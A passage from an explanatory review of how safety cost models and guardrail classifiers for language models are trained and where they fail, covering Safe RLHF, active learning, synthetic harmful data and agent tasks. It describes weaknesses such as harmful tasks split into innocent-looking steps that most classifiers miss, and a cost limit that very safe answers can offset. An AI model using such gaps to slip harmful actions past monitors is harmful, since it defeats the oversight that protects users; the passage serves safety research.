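Here $\theta$ is the language model's weights, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer and $R$ is the predicted helpfulness. As in the robot methods, a weight $\lambda$ on the cost rises while the average cost is over the limit. Unlike a robot's cost of 0 or 1, this cost can be negative, so very safe answers can offset a harmful one. In the second and third rounds, the average had to be −3 or lower. For example, nine answers at −5 and one at +10 average −3.5, which is within the limit.

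Later methods tighten this constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that requires a high-confidence guarantee and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. But a stricter limit does not help when the cost model scores a harmful answer as safe.

### Three rounds of shrinking evidence

The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, and trained three successors called Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, the latest model wrote several answers to each prompt for the crowdworkers to judge. A prompt counted as "solved" once the model no longer gave harmful answers to it.

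| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the answers | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 |
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Existing safety prompts already solved | 10% | 49% | 72% |
| New prompts found by people | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Labeled pairs of answers | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Pairs with at least one harmful answer | 59% | 38% | 17% |
| Cost model's accuracy on comparisons | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
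| Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

On a separate set of test prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The paper gives the rates for Beaver-v1 and v2 only in a plot, but the training pairs give a rough idea. With each pair counted as two answers, the harmful share was 51% for Alpaca-7B, 30% for Beaver-v1 and 11% for Beaver-v2. The prompts changed between rounds, so these shares are not strictly comparable.

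To find 1,000 harmful answers, a team would have to collect about 1,900 answers at Alpaca-7B's harm rate on the test prompts, or about 41,000 at Beaver-v3's. Before the second round, members of the research team therefore began searching for prompts that still produced harm, especially ones that exposed weaknesses the original prompts had missed. Dai and colleagues credit this search with making the later models safer, but they did not train a version without the new prompts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

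Even with these additions, the cost model had less harm to learn from in each successive round. Its accuracy in round three also overstates how well it performed. If the test answers had the same mix as the training pairs, a model that labeled every answer safe would have scored about 89%, slightly higher than the cost model did.

The default score for unfamiliar answers may also have drifted. The label terms are an ordinary cross-entropy loss, so $C$ acts as a log-odds. The best constant score was about 0.1 in round one and

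$$\ln \frac{0.115}{0.885} \approx -2.0$$

in round three. If the cost model reverts to a constant on unfamiliar answers, as many of the networks that Kang and colleagues tested did, it would call them safe more confidently after each round. The experiments did not test this.

### False alarms and a replacement cost model

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite problem, a cost model that flags far too many answers as harmful. It attributes this to training on pairwise comparisons. When both answers are safe, the loss still pushes the slightly worse one's score higher. Also, $k$ answers produce $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels.

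The comparisons are a doubtful explanation for the false alarms, because the loss that Dai and colleagues print includes both answers' labels with every pair. Suppose a safe answer scores 0 and is compared with four safer ones that score −1. Each comparison pushes the first answer's score up with a strength of $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$, for a total of 1.08. Its label pushes the score down with a strength of 0.5 each time it is counted. If the label counted once, the score would rise above zero and the safe answer would become a false alarm. In the printed loss, the label counts four times, for a total of 2, which keeps the score below zero.

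Sensitivity to particular words is more plausible. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. The original cost model scored this answer as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues trained a replacement on 2,500 answers labeled safe or unsafe, without comparisons. They deliberately included harmless answers with alarming words, which could explain much of the improvement regardless of the loss function.

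They ran both cost models on 1,000 answers from a chatbot trained with Safe RLHF, and human experts checked the answers that each model called safe:

| Cost model | Called safe | Experts agreed | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Replacement | 786 | 714 | 72 |

The experts judged at least 714 of the 1,000 answers safe, but the original model labeled only 86 of those safe, so it raised at least 628 false alarms. The replacement was far more usable, but it missed nine times as many harmful answers as the original. At most 286 answers were harmful, so the replacement missed at least a quarter of them.

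Pandit and colleagues also used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmless requests containing alarming words with harmful ones. A higher score means the two were told apart better. For answers from the same chatbot, the replacement's judgments scored 0.91, human judgments 0.89, and the original's 0.07. They attribute the low score to the original's sensitivity to particular words. A different threshold might have removed some of its false alarms.

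### Choosing which text to label

Searching for harm by hand tends to turn up the kinds that people already have in mind. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested whether a classifier can recover from such a start. They used social media comments, of which 1.34% were hate speech against a religious group. The classifier started with 50 hateful comments, all directed at Muslims, and 50 others. It then chose 1,000 more comments for labelling, 100 at a time. The results are averages over 25 runs:

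| Comments chosen for labelling | Hate against Muslims caught | Hate against other religions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Those the classifier was least certain about | 10% | 2% |
| Random | 49% | 17% |
| Those least like the labeled set | 53% | 55% |

Asking about comments the classifier was uncertain about did worse than choosing at random, because the classifier was confidently wrong about hate against other groups. The best method trained a second network to tell labeled comments from unlabeled ones, then chose the comments that network rated most likely to be unlabeled. It found 101 hateful comments, 94 of them about other religions. Chirra and colleagues likewise found that novelty was a better guide than uncertainty for choosing a robot's runs.

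However, another method that also chose comments far from the labeled ones did no better than random selection on the missing groups, so novelty alone is not enough. The reason is unclear from the experiments. With every method, more than four in five flagged comments were false alarms. On an easier task with news articles, nearly every method, including those based on uncertainty, found the missing topic.

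*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a similar search in a guardrail, a classifier that the company Sangfor runs for its customers to screen chatbot conversations. The system picks out conversations that differ more from the training data than 99% of the training examples do, then groups similar ones. Staff decide whether each group represents a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people talk about, or noise. If the harm is new, a language model generates more examples of it. Requests for help with gambling were one such harm.

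A safety filter like UNISafe would block an unfamiliar action, whereas this system only sends it to a person for review. That avoids many mistaken blocks, but a new kind of harm gets through until someone reviews it. The threshold also flags about 1% of ordinary traffic by design, or 10,000 of every million conversations, so the staff rely on the grouping to keep the work manageable.

### Writing the harmful examples

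Developers can also have language models write the missing examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) generates about 1.26 million prompts from a written set of rules. About 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to breaking a rule, and 17% are ordinary. This mix removes the class imbalance, and the borderline harmless prompts are meant to limit false alarms. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) uses 74 open models to write pairs of similarly worded examples, one risky and one harmless. A classifier trained on such pairs can't succeed just by reacting to alarming words, the way the cost model reacted to the locksmith.

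*YouthSafe* (2025), which trained a classifier to detect risks to young people, gives the clearest measurement of what synthetic examples add. When trained without them, the classifier missed 33% of unsafe conversations, up from 11%. The researchers suggest that the synthetic examples helped by balancing the categories of risk. Three widely used classifiers missed more than 84% of the cases in a category that covers self-harm, grooming and mental health, while another missed 25%.

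Generated examples can have wrong labels, especially when they fall close to the edge of a rule. *BARRED* (2026) has language models debate each label before training on it. Small models trained on the resulting data matched or beat much larger ones on four tasks, and removing the debate made the data worse. Most chatbots refuse to write harmful text, so *UniGuard* (2026) used an uncensored model.

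These methods still depend on a person or a model to identify each harm first. It is less clear how well a classifier handles harms missing from its training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) ran four tests, each leaving a different risk topic out of the training data. In three of them, the classifier did about as well on the missing topic as it did with full training. This is encouraging, but the remaining data still covered many other kinds of harm, and pretraining gives a language model some knowledge of nearly every topic, whereas a robot that has never seen a cliff has no such background.

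Subtle cases seem harder than new topics. In *NodeSyn* (2026), chatbots gave many unsafe answers to questions about self-harm, yet separate safety classifiers flagged only 0.06% to 4.21% of the exchanges. The researchers suspect that these classifiers recognise explicit content and miss harm that depends on context.

### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgment, unlike deciding whether a robot went over a cliff. The crowdworkers in Safe RLHF had passed a test that eliminated about two thirds of candidates, yet they agreed about safety only 66.5% of the time. Collecting more examples can't settle a disagreement about what the label means. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) compared five classifiers that differed in size by a factor of more than 100. All of them did poorly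 on the same three of seven harm categories, which the paper attributes to how the categories were defined. Some errors that look like missed violations may therefore reflect disagreement about the rule.

Generating harmful answers also doesn't require simulating a physical state. ReQueST needs a world model to show a person what a fall would look like, and the picture may be wrong. With a language model, the generated text is itself what the cost model has to judge. Producing it also takes little effort. HaloGuard's data include 440,545 harmful prompts, and no laboratory could crash a real robot that many times. The difficulty is making the generated text resemble what users and chatbots will write.

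The comparison is closer again when a language model acts on a computer, because harm can then depend on a sequence of steps. *AgentHazard* (2026) split harmful tasks into steps that each looked innocent. None of the safety classifiers it tested flagged more than 5% of the tasks when given only the first step, and the best flagged 27% when given all the steps. Three versions of one classifier, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all flagged between 15% and 17% when given all the steps, which suggests that the limit was the training data rather than model size. Developers can generate records of such tasks too, but *UniGuard* warns that synthetic records may not capture the complexity of real systems.
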